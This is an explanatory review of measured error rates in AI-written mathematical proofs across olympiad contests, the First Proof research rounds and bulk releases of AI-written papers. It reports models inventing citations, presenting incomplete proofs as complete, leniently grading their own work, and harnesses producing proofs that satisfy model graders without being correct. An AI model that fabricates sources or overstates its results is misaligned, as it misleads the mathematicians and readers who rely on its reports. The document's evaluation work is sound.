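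Each of the four judges had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or had reached the last stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the 2024 contest to settle differences in how they marked. The USAMO does not publish marking schemes, so the judges wrote their own, using solutions they had checked from a popular online forum. They saw only the models' finished solutions, not the preliminary reasoning, and in the first round they did not see the models' names.

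In that first round, all six models (o3-mini, o1-pro, Claude 3.7, QwQ, Flash-Thinking and the original DeepSeek-R1) earned less than 5% of the points. The team later added five more, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out before the contest. It earned 10.3 of 42 points, or about 25%, so at least three quarters of its proofs were invalid. The seven weakest of the eleven models wrote 168 solutions, and only one, by Grok 3, earned full marks, which is an error rate of over 99%.

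The judges sorted the first failure in each solution into four classes:

- **Logic**: a fallacy or an unjustified leap. Claude 3.7 proved a claim for a single index and then used it for all indices.
- **Assumption**: an unproved or incorrect assumption that later steps depend on. In the geometry problem, o3-mini tacitly placed a point outside a circle, which is wrong.
- **Creativity**: a strategy that cannot succeed. One problem describes a game between Alice and Bob. Most models argued that Bob wins, but Alice has a winning strategy.
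- **Algebra or arithmetic**: a miscalculation that ruins the argument.

DeepSeek-R1's work on Problem 5 is a good example of a miscalculation. The problem asks for every positive integer k such that

(1/(n + 1)) × [C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ]

is an integer for all positive integers n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from n. The answer is every even k. DeepSeek-R1 tested k = 4 and found no trouble up to n = 6. At n = 7 it gave the sum in brackets as 1,894,391, which is not divisible by 8, so it ruled out k = 4. The eight numbers C(7, i) are 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7 and 1, and their fourth powers actually add up to 3,395,016, which is 8 × 424,377. A careful reader could have caught the mistake without a calculator. The eight numbers come in equal pairs, so the sum has to be even. The judges gave all four of the model's attempts at this problem zero points.

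Errors of this kind were fairly uncommon, and the judges found the models good at routine algebra. Flawed logic was the most frequent failure. Models often called a crucial step trivial and skipped its proof. On the geometry problem, 9 of the 44 solutions were correct, and all nine used long algebraic calculations rather than geometric insight. When Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled, it tended to invent sources. All four of its solutions to Problem 6 cited works that the judges could not find.

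### Larger human-graded collections

Six problems are a small sample. *The Open Proof Corpus*, released in June 2025, is far larger, with human verdicts on over 5,000 proofs of more than 1,000 contest problems. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), a review of AI tools for mathematical research, reports that the human graders accepted 43% of the proofs, which gives an error rate of 57%. This figure pools several models and many contests, so it is not the error rate of any particular model. It is lower than the USAMO figures partly because the problems were different.

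Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer on the corpus's final-answer problems lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

Google DeepMind's IMO-Bench followed in November 2025. In its proof section, IMO-ProofBench, graders mark complete solutions to olympiad-style problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the company's Deep Think system earned 65.7% of the points on the advanced problems, 42.4 percentage points more than the best model from any other developer. By the strict standard, at least 34% of Deep Think's proofs and at least 76% of the other model's were invalid.

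In February 2026, *Escaping the Cognitive Well* described a harness built on ordinary Gemini models. Its best run outscored the version of Deep Think that had reached gold level at the IMO on the same advanced problems. Human graders, including IMO medalists and contest problem writers, ranked the harness behind only Google's Aletheia.

### Gold-level scores at the 2025 IMO

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is harder than most national contests. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* reported that each fully solved five of the six problems. A system's error rate was one in six if it also submitted a failed proof for the sixth problem, or zero in five if it submitted nothing for that problem. Either way the sample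 is tiny, and the 95% interval for one failure in six runs from 3% to 56%.

OpenAI reported, in an announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, that its system worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Models publicly available at the time did much worse, and none that independent graders tested on the same problems reached 40%.

Google DeepMind took part by invitation and announced that IMO coordinators had officially graded and certified its solutions. OpenAI did not enter. It tried the problems after they were published, so its score was unofficial.

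Some people involved in the contest also disputed the word "official" in Google's case. vEnhance (2025) explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that IMO graders, called coordinators, work from a marking scheme set before the exam, and that the leaders of each national team see their own students' solutions. Another coordinator, whose comments appear in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, recalled representatives of AI companies walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot. This coordinator pointed out that real coordination also involves discussion with other coordinators to keep marks consistent. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best".

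Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, was more concerned with how the companies had produced the proofs. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, he said the IMO could not validate their methods, including how much computing power they used and whether humans were involved.

The proofs were probably as good as claimed. Both companies published them, and a reader in the coordinator's discussion thread who went through the solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 5 thought they all contained valid proofs. But outsiders could not learn how many failed attempts came before them, and that number matters a great deal for estimating how often such a system goes wrong.

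### The 2026 contests

The next USAMO took place in March 2026. MathArena, an evaluation platform run by ETH Zurich and the research institute INSAIT, tested models on it soon afterwards. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports these results, to which the last column adds the limits on the error rate:

| Model | Share of points | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.24% | 5% to 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | at least 26% |
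| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | at least 53% |
| Step-3.5-Flash (open-weight) | 44.6% | at least 55% |

GPT-5.5 later raised the top score to 98%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform. The model's error rate was therefore between 2% and 14%. A jury of language models first marked the solutions, and team members then reviewed every one by hand. The paper cautions that contests this small can show the field's progress but cannot reliably rank models. MathArena also submitted a set of solutions to the official jury of the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer, an undergraduate contest, without telling the jurors that a language model had written them.

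The 2026 IMO was held in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, and a gold medal required 29 points. Of the perfect scores reported for it, the best documented is Claude Opus 5's, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The model wrote four solutions to each problem without tools or a harness. Three models, two of them Anthropic's own, judged the solutions against marking schemes that another model had written and Anthropic had checked. All three accepted all 24 solutions. Human experts then graded the first solution to each problem and gave all six full marks.

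The result is impressive, though it comes from the model's own developer. Zero errors in six human-graded proofs are statistically compatible with an error rate as high as 39%. For 24 independent proofs the upper limit would be 14%, but four attempts at the same problem are not independent.

The Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) and Huawei claimed perfect scores for their respective systems, dots-note-3.0 and Celia. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported RedNote's score as fact. But NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* and Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) both rely on Xiaohongshu's own statement for the claim that the organizers graded its solutions. None of the three reports quotes a confirmation from the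 organizers. Huawei's quoted statement praises Celia's abilities but does not mention who marked its work.

Xiaohongshu's account is plausible, since official IMO graders marked at least one other AI entry that year. Xiaohongshu also says the rules forbade people to give hints, edit the answers or choose among several solutions. However, as Asharq Al-Awsat notes, neither company published how many attempts its system had made, so outsiders cannot tell how many wrong proofs each system wrote and discarded.

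NVIDIA's Nemotron, whose model weights anyone can download, was the entry with confirmed official grading. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 30 points, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. By the strict standard, two of its six submitted proofs were invalid.

Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), by the makers of a coding tool, covers a wider range of models. Two models graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and a third settled disagreements. Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem. Because the post lists the scores problem by problem, it is possible to count the proofs that fell short of 7 points:

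| System | Weights | Graders | Selection | Points | Invalid proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | closed | people | first of four attempts | 42 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Cline) | closed | models | best of several | 42 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Cline) | closed | models | best of several | 41 | 1 of 6 |
| Kimi K3 (Cline) | open | models | best of several | 35 | 2 of 6 |
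| Nemotron (Moshkov and colleagues) | open | IMO graders | best of hundreds | 30 | 2 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (Cline) | open | models | best of several | 30 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Cline) | open | models | best of several | 30 | 3 of 6 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro (Cline) | open | models | best of several | 30 | 3 of 6 |
| GLM 5.2 (Cline) | open | models | best of several | 21 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B (Cline) | open | models | best of several | 16 | 5 of 6 |

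A model can earn a gold-medal score with an error rate of 50%. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed the cutoff with three complete proofs and partial credit on the other three problems.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the same problems under stricter rules. A proof earned 7 points only if it was complete, and 0 if any step the argument depended on was unproved. A frontier model that had not written the proof audited each run, and three past IMO medalists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 completed the whole contest in both its developer's coding agent and the AutoFyn harness. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0 points from the harness, so it cannot have averaged more than 40 without it. That implies an error rate of at least 5%, which the perfect score in Cline's best-of-several test would not show.

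These results suggest that the strongest models tested on the 2026 olympiads write an invalid proof between almost never and about one time in seven. Open-weight models do worse. The better ones fail on a third to a half of IMO problems even with several tries, and small ones such as Qwen 3.6 35B fail on most. If dots-note-3.0's perfect score is accurate, it will be an exception once its weights are public. Xiaohongshu promised in July to release them "in the near future". The 2025 error rates of 75% and more are a poor guide to any model a mathematician would choose today.

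### Whether the models really improved

**Contamination.** A model might have seen the solutions during training and merely reproduced them. This is very unlikely for the 2026 IMO, because Claude Opus 5's knowledge ends in May 2026, two months before the contest, and the problems came out after the training cutoff of every model in the *AutoFyn Technical Report*. New contest problems can still resemble old ones, and a model trained on thousands of olympiad solutions will recognize many standard tricks. For the 2025 IMO, Google also gave Deep Think a collection of past solutions and some general hints, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. But students prepare in much the same way, and recognizing a trick isn't the same as remembering a proof. Contamination is a more serious worry for fixed collections such as IMO-ProofBench, whose problems may be in later models' training data.

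Choosing the best of many attempts explains part of the improvement, especially for open-weight models. Nemotron's first round produced 384 candidate proofs per problem, 16 from each of three versions of the model under each of eight prompts. Panels of model graders scored the candidates, and the system then rewrote the promising ones using the graders' criticisms, with up to 192 new attempts in each later round. The same GLM 5.2 model scored 20.7 points in its developer's coding agent and 32.0 in the AutoFyn harness, which reduced its minimum error rate from 51% to 24% by the formula above. Moshkov and colleagues recount a similar effect in 2025, when a harness that drafted, checked and revised proofs reached gold level with publicly available models.

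But selection can find a good proof only if the model writes one. In the 2025 USAMO test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on all four attempts at three of the six problems, and it earned almost nothing on a fourth. Even if a perfect judge had picked its best attempt at each problem, the model would have scored at most about 15 points out of 42. Claude Opus 5 scored 42 in a one-shot format without such selection. Anthropic reran only attempts that hit the length limit, which affected one solution. So for the strongest models, most of the improvement must come from the models themselves rather than selection.

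Contest difficulty varies from year to year, which matters most when interpreting the 2025 gold medals. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the 2025 contest had five easy-to-medium problems and one extremely hard one, so solving the five showed little new. Earlier that year, a version of Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem that the article rates as medium-hard.

The 2026 IMO is harder to dismiss as easy. Perfect scores were roughly as rare among human contestants as in 2025, with seven of 666 earning full marks compared with five of about 630. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report*, models below the frontier also solved Problem 3 in none of their 18 runs with a coding agent or the AutoFyn harness. Still, good results on one or two contests do not carry over to every kind of olympiad problem. GPT-5.5 earned 98% of the points on the 2026 USAMO, but 43.5% of its solutions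 to the olympiad combinatorics problems in ComBench fell short of full marks.

People marked all the solutions in the 2025 USAMO test, but models did much of the marking in 2026. If models mark more leniently than people, scores could rise without any improvement in the proofs. Some early model graders marked far more leniently. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini grade its own solutions, it awarded an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while people had awarded 0.9.

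The newer graders are much better, and there are human checks on the main results. People reviewed the USAMO 2026 solutions, and experts agreed with the model panel on all six of the Opus 5 proofs they read. Official IMO graders gave Nemotron's proofs 30 points, while its internal grader and a separate jury of models each estimated about 32. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, the two with incomplete proofs. The error is small, but both sets of model graders made it, so adding more of the same graders would not necessarily have caught it.

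A harness that revises its proofs until a model approves them may also end up with proofs that satisfy the grader but are still wrong. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* treats disagreement between its automatic and human graders as a possible sign of this. No human checked the open-weight results in Cline's test, so the true error rates of those models are probably somewhat higher than the table shows.

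## Error rates on research problems graded by referees

Thousands of people can mark an olympiad solution, but a proof in a narrow research field may have only a few dozen competent readers, and for a new result they have no model answer to compare it with. First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. The referees therefore know what is true, and no model can have met the solution in training because it has never been online. The project has run three rounds of ten problems, each under different rules:

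| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Who judged the proofs | informal online discussion | about 30 referees | about 30 referees |
| Scale | none | four verdicts | −1 to 1 |
| Refereed proofs | none | 39 | 45 |

### February: confident proofs without referees

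Eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medalist Martin Hairer, posted the first ten problems in early February with encrypted answers, which they unlocked on the 13th. According to the Greek newspaper *Ta Nea*, the mathematicians had already tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, and found that the best public systems struggled with many of the questions when given one attempt. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and that experts who read the proofs found two of them correct.

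That is an error rate of 80%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 94%. The rate for a typical response may have been higher. *First Proof Solutions and Comments* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) discusses the best responses that the organizers could get from public systems. If the two valid proofs come from that selection, the discarded responses were presumably worse.

OpenAI published its own attempt on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it a one-week side project, done "mostly by querying one of the models we’re currently training". OpenAI has given two lists of the proofs it considers likely to be correct. One has six, for Problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, and the other omits Problem 2. The Sociable presents six as the later count, but it also reports that mathematicians had found possible holes in at least one of the six, which would be a reason to reduce the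 count to five. Both counts are OpenAI's own estimates after feedback from experts, and no panel of referees graded the proofs.

People also contributed to the result. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the team arranged exchanges between the new model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts. The Sociable reports that mathematicians with expertise in the relevant fields worked alongside the models, although First Proof's rules excluded human mathematical ideas. Because of the selection, even six correct proofs out of ten would not give the model's error rate on a single attempt. OpenAI conceded that its process was "not as clean as we would like".

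Other entries were also hard to interpret. Several seemed to be the product of weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked, and Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, asked Scientific American how anyone could tell the human contribution from the AI's. The organizers also found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. Scientific American later wrote that the companies' internal efforts in February vastly outperformed their public models. That may well be true, but human selection could explain part of the difference.

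### June: 39 solutions and 30 referees

For the June round, the organizers ran every system themselves. Each system received the ten problems as text and had 24 hours to return ten papers of at most 12 pages, with no further human contact. It could call models over the internet and, to a limited extent, fetch research papers. The mathematicians who contributed problems agreed not to discuss them with any AI system unless its provider stored nothing, and not to work for AI companies from March to September. First Proof takes unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't use them to pay its editors.

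Nature described the round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* points out that only public models could take part, which excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The round therefore tested models a mathematician could buy in May 2026, which weren't the best that existed.

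OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered from a single prompt. The other three entrants were university harnesses. ProofCouncil comes from the team behind the research-level benchmark IMProofBench, which has members at ETH Zurich and Aarhus. Its main model was GPT-5.5 Pro. UCLA's Moonshot Harness used only GPT-5.5 Pro, and Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The editors gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that the referees could not tell which system had written what. Once the referees had given their verdicts on a solution, the editors settled on a single one. Counting the published decisions of Abouzaid and colleagues gives the following:

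| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Error rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 of 9 (33%) | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 (50%) | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 (50%) | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 of 10 (90%) | $1,014 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 22 of 39 (56%) | $9,116 |

More than half of the proofs failed. Many of the failures came from Momus, whose team reported that at least four model calls showed signs of timeouts that corrupted the run. Without Momus, the error rate is 13 of 29, or 45%.

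This report counts six passes for ProofCouncil, although First Proof's October announcement implies seven. The seventh is presumably Problem 6. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem, and the editors thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have too, but ProofCouncil never submitted a proof to check, so six is the safer count.

Harnesses varied a lot in how much they helped. The Moonshot Harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed two problems that its base model failed, Problems 3 and 5, but spent 61% of its money on the three problems it failed.

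Twenty-two of the 39 solutions failed. If these were independent trials, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from 41% to 71%. The real uncertainty is larger because the solutions cover only ten problems and three of the four systems share a base model. On Problem 3, for example, the Moonshot Harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro built their failed proofs on the same pair of unsupported lemmas.

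### Repairs that nobody needs to check

A flawed proof could pass only if the referee would trust a specialist's repair without checking it. The Moonshot Harness's solution to Problem 2 passed. One of its steps looked unclear at first, but further analysis showed that it followed immediately from a formula in linear algebra textbooks.

ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8, on matroids (abstract structures that generalize linear independence), relied on a supposed fact from the literature, with two citations. One source proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a way to prove it, but they agreed that a proof would take substantial work. Any such repair would itself need to be checked. On Problem 10, a referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix ProofCouncil's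 write-up, and the editors asked for major revisions.

The editors' summaries describe a few disagreements between referees, but none over whether a solution should pass, so the 56% figure does not seem to depend on borderline decisions. On Problem 1, the referees disagreed over whether ProofCouncil's proof was flawless or needed minor revisions, and on Problem 8, over whether to reject its proof or ask for major revisions.

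Accepting only the five flawless solutions would raise the error rate to 34 of 39, or 87%. But according to the summaries, most of the twelve solutions given minor revisions had correct mathematics and were marked down for missing citations and poor writing. So 56% is probably much closer to the share of proofs that are invalid.

The citation faults were still serious. Problem 2 is a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that its author, Richard Schwartz, published in 2025. All three passing solutions adapted his published argument. ProofCouncil and the Moonshot Harness kept his labels T, B, D and H but did not cite the paper, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited it only as background. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a study of how models do on randomly sampled conjectures, lists this among the round's main findings because the same conduct by a human author would count as plagiarism.

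A passing answer did not always settle the whole question. On Problem 3, about weighted coin tosses, ProofCouncil disproved the inequality for every probability p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k with any positive integer k, and for p = 2/k with k at least 6. The problem's authors had proved it for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using a link to a famous conjecture that ProofCouncil missed. Neither answer is complete, but the referees judged ProofCouncil's mathematics correct and new, and passed it.

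### A valid proof on Problem 5

Problem 5 concerns a version of the heat equation, which describes how temperature spreads along a rod. Random noise disturbs the rod everywhere, and an extra push acts only where the temperature is exactly zero. The question is whether the equation can have more than one invariant measure, or statistical steady state. The push is so concentrated that the standard methods do not apply. The three mathematicians who contributed the problem needed four to five weeks to show that there is at most one.

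ProofCouncil found a different proof. It first bounds the total effect of the push using the stochastic sewing lemma, a recent tool for adding up many small and irregular contributions. With that bound, the proof can treat the push as a small disturbance of the plain noisy heat equation, whose steady state is known. It then shows that any outcome with probability zero in that steady state also has probability zero for the disturbed equation at any later time, whatever the starting temperatures. Uniqueness follows by a classical argument. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless, and one of its intermediate results is stronger than the corresponding result in the human proof.

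ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also produced a proof presented as complete, which relied on a similar property and labeled it the "key point". The proof cited a theorem as if it held for every starting point, but the theorem covers only *almost* every starting point. A second steady state could in principle be concentrated entirely on the exceptions, so the wrong citation hid the main difficulty of the problem. The referees rejected the proof, and the editors remarked that someone outside the field would have had trouble isolating the error.

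The other two systems made less progress and also claimed less. The Moonshot Harness listed conditions that would imply uniqueness but stated that it had not shown that the equation meets any of them. Momus described its answer as partial.

### Four failures on Problem 4

Larry Guth of MIT contributed Problem 4, which is about maps that wrap one four-dimensional box once over another without enlarging the area of any surface. Let the sides of the first box be R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₄ and those of the second S₁ ≤ S₂ ≤ S₃ ≤ S₄. The task is to show that for some constant k > 0, whenever R₁ ≤ kS₁, at least one of two inequalities must hold:

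R₃R₄ > kS₃S₄ or R₁R₂R₃R₄ > kS₁S₂^(1/2)S₃^(3/2)S₄

Guth had spent about two weeks on it as a postdoc, giving it a third of his working time. No system came close to a proof, and each failed differently:

- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that is essentially the problem itself and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. The paper contains no such statement.
- The Moonshot Harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts.
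- Momus stated two false inequalities on the first page. If every side of both boxes grows by a factor of c, the left sides grow by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so the inequalities cannot hold at every scale.
- ProofCouncil made some progress beyond the literature and made clear that it had not proved the result. It reduced the problem to a complicated inequality, but gave no reason to think that the inequality is true.

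This attempt by ProofCouncil cost $951, the highest cost for any system on any problem in the round. ChatGPT's attempt, which included an invented theorem, cost $10.

### Careful routine steps and missing hard ones

Referees complained that both good and bad proofs spell out the easy parts and skip the hard ones. The Moonshot Harness's solution to Problem 9, which passed, includes a line explaining that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 was readable and covered the easy material at length, but the crucial step was a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important books unrelated to the claim. On Problem 3, ChatGPT correctly reduced the main case to two lemmas, but its sources contain neither. A slightly weaker version of one lemma would already imply a form of an open conjecture.

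In at least seven of the 22 failed solutions, a decisive step relied on a source that does not contain or support what the system took from it. By contrast, in Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's small audit of Gemini 2.5 Flash, unsupported claims usually had no reference. A claim with a real-looking reference is arguably more dangerous, because the reader has to open the source to discover the problem. Two specialists lost a good deal of time to ProofCouncil's claim about matroids in this way.

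In five of the failed solutions, the model stated that its proof was incomplete, at least in places. Of the 34 solutions without such a statement, half (17) failed. None of the five came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. OpenAI supplied that model's prompt, which instructed it not to return until it had a complete proof, and this may have made it less likely to submit a partial one.

The systems' failures did not closely match the problems that people find hardest. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four to five months of serious effort into the work behind Problem 6, and both GPT-based systems that submitted a proof got it right, with ChatGPT's attempt costing $11. The mathematicians who wrote Problem 8 rated it as a technical proposition within reach of an advanced graduate student and gave a sufficiently advanced AI a 40–50% chance of verifying the key construction, but all four systems failed. Problem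 7, which took the mathematicians who wrote it a few hours, was the only one that every system solved.

The systems' success seems to depend more on whether a similar result has been published than on how quickly a human solved the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues note that the systems did best on problems that resemble published results. The Möbius problem is the clearest example. Its author had spent about four years, off and on, on the original theorem, but the systems could follow his published argument.

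*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes Ansatz, a later harness from a UCLA group that overlaps with the Moonshot team, and reports that it passed all ten of the same problems, including Guth's. But the verifier was a model, which accepted nine full solutions and a partial answer to Problem 3. The paper rightly distinguishes such outcomes from expert validation. Until specialists have read the proofs, these ten passes cannot be compared with the five that referees gave the Moonshot Harness.

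### October: negative scores and an open-weight system

First Proof tested five systems between 2 and 5 October, and thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade the results. Two days before the meeting, OpenAI released more than 350 AI-written findings that no such panel had reviewed. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that some of the papers later needed correction or withdrawal.

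Because a wrong proof could now score below zero, a system had a reason to withhold one it doubted. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) marks missing submissions only for Siege, so the other four systems evidently submitted all ten proofs:

| System | Base models | Submitted | Correct | Error rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and four others | 10 | 9 | 10% | $1,888 |
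| GPT-6 Astra | itself | 10 | 7 | 30% | $36 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 40% | – |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 | 60% | – |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 | 100% | about $2,000 |
| All | | 45 | 23 | 49% | |

A dash means First Proof's announcement gives no cost. Across all five systems, 22 of 45 submissions (49%) failed. Excluding Humanize, the only system built on an open-weight model, 12 of 35 (34%) failed.

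All ten of Humanize's proofs contained major errors. This is hard to explain by bad luck, since the 95% interval for the error rate starts at 72%. Reviewers found Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. In Cline's test on the 2026 IMO, only two of six proofs by Humanize's base model, Kimi K3, had failed. Good results on olympiad problems evidently did not carry over to these research problems, at least in this harness.

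First Proof lists only MerLean's two base models and mentions no proof assistant, although the name suggests Lean, which is one. MerLean's score is therefore not evidence for or against formal checking. In the table, MerLean solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra, one of its base models, did alone. This could be chance with so few problems, but a harness can also make results worse.

The systems also had different setups. First Proof gave GPT-6 Astra a prompt and set its reasoning effort to the maximum. Anthropic publishes the core of Siege as a "skill", a package of instructions for Claude. ProofCouncil could use five models from three companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table therefore compares combinations of models, instructions and computing budgets, so Siege's score does not measure Claude alone.

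Extra computing lowered ProofCouncil's error rate, but it was expensive. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra and cost $1,852 more, or $926 for each additional problem. First Proof raises the concern that access to computing may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. That concern seems reasonable, although ProofCouncil cost 41% less than in June and GPT-6 Astra cost less than a third as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

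A correct proof could still be poorly cited or poorly explained. Reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's responses had a negative average score for exposition.

### Whether the three rounds show a trend

The public models that the organizers tried in February got two problems right, OpenAI's public model got five in June, and its successor got seven in October. The individual steps are weak evidence of improvement. If the June and October models were equally good and solved 12 of their 20 problems between them, as they did, a split at least as uneven as 5 and 7 would occur 65% of the time. For February's 2 and October's 7, the corresponding figure is about 7%, so an improvement over the whole eight months is likely but not certain on these counts alone.

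The rounds were also graded differently. February's count comes from the organizers' reading of the best responses. June's passes required a verdict of minor revisions or better, while October's required an average of 0.5 on a new scale, and the two cutoffs may not be equally strict. The limit on the length of the human proofs also rose from five pages to twelve. Longer proofs leave more room for error, so the October problems may have been harder. If so, the counts understate the progress. But length is a crude measure of difficulty, as Problem 6 shows for solving time.

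One outside result is close to the June figures. On IMProofBench, the team's own benchmark, GPT-5.4 gave a complete solution 49% of the time, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on half of First Proof's ten problems. The agreement is partly luck, because the two tests use different questions and standards, but it makes it less likely that First Proof's problems were unusually hard.

Selection is a bigger worry for anyone who wants to apply these rates elsewhere. None of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had solved any of the ten June problems in preliminary trials with a 30-minute limit. The direct effect of this filter was probably modest. Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, puts the number of candidate problems at around 20, and the organizers dropped only two after the trials. If both had stayed in and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved them, its error rate would have been 5 of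 12, or 42%, instead of 50%. The larger selection happened earlier, when the organizers asked for problems that need a nonstandard insight.

The filter put Momus at a disadvantage, however. Momus was built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it was tested on ten problems that its own base model had already failed to solve. GPT-5.5 Pro was left out of the trials because it was not available under terms that prevented the problems from being stored. If it had been included, some of the problems it later solved would probably have been removed, which would have raised its error rate. The gap between Momus's 90% error rate and ChatGPT's 50% therefore exaggerates the difference between the underlying models.

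The same filter can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, and a tester discards every problem it solves on the first try, the model scores zero on the rest. On a second try, it will solve about 30% of them without having improved. Some of the rise from none of the ten problems in April to five in late May may come from this effect, in addition to the stronger model and the longer time limit. A random sample of mathematical questions would avoid it, and *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* takes that approach with a collection of conjectures called OpenConjecture. But nobody yet has proofs of open conjectures for referees to compare with.

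## Errors in large collections of AI-written proofs

First Proof's referees read every proof that the systems submitted. AI companies also publish their models' proofs in bulk, and nobody has read an entire bulk collection as carefully. OpenAI released the largest, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 6 October 2026. Within about a day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, which is only a lower bound on the share that needed correcting.

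### Proofs that nobody publishes and proofs that nobody reads

Companies discard the proofs they believe are wrong before publishing a collection, so its error rate depends on this filter as well as on the model. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at open problems and 100 of its proofs are valid, an error rate of 90%. A checker that approves 90% of the valid proofs and 10% of the invalid ones lets through 90 of each, so half of the published proofs are wrong. A stricter checker that approves the same share of valid proofs but only 1% of the invalid ones lets through 90 valid proofs and 9 invalid ones, which lowers the published error rate to about 9%.

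According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to its model and published the results it judged significant. The 722 papers form 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a publication. On the other 91%, the model may have failed to produce a proof, produced one that OpenAI found to be wrong, or correctly proved a result that OpenAI judged insignificant. These outcomes would imply very different things about the model.

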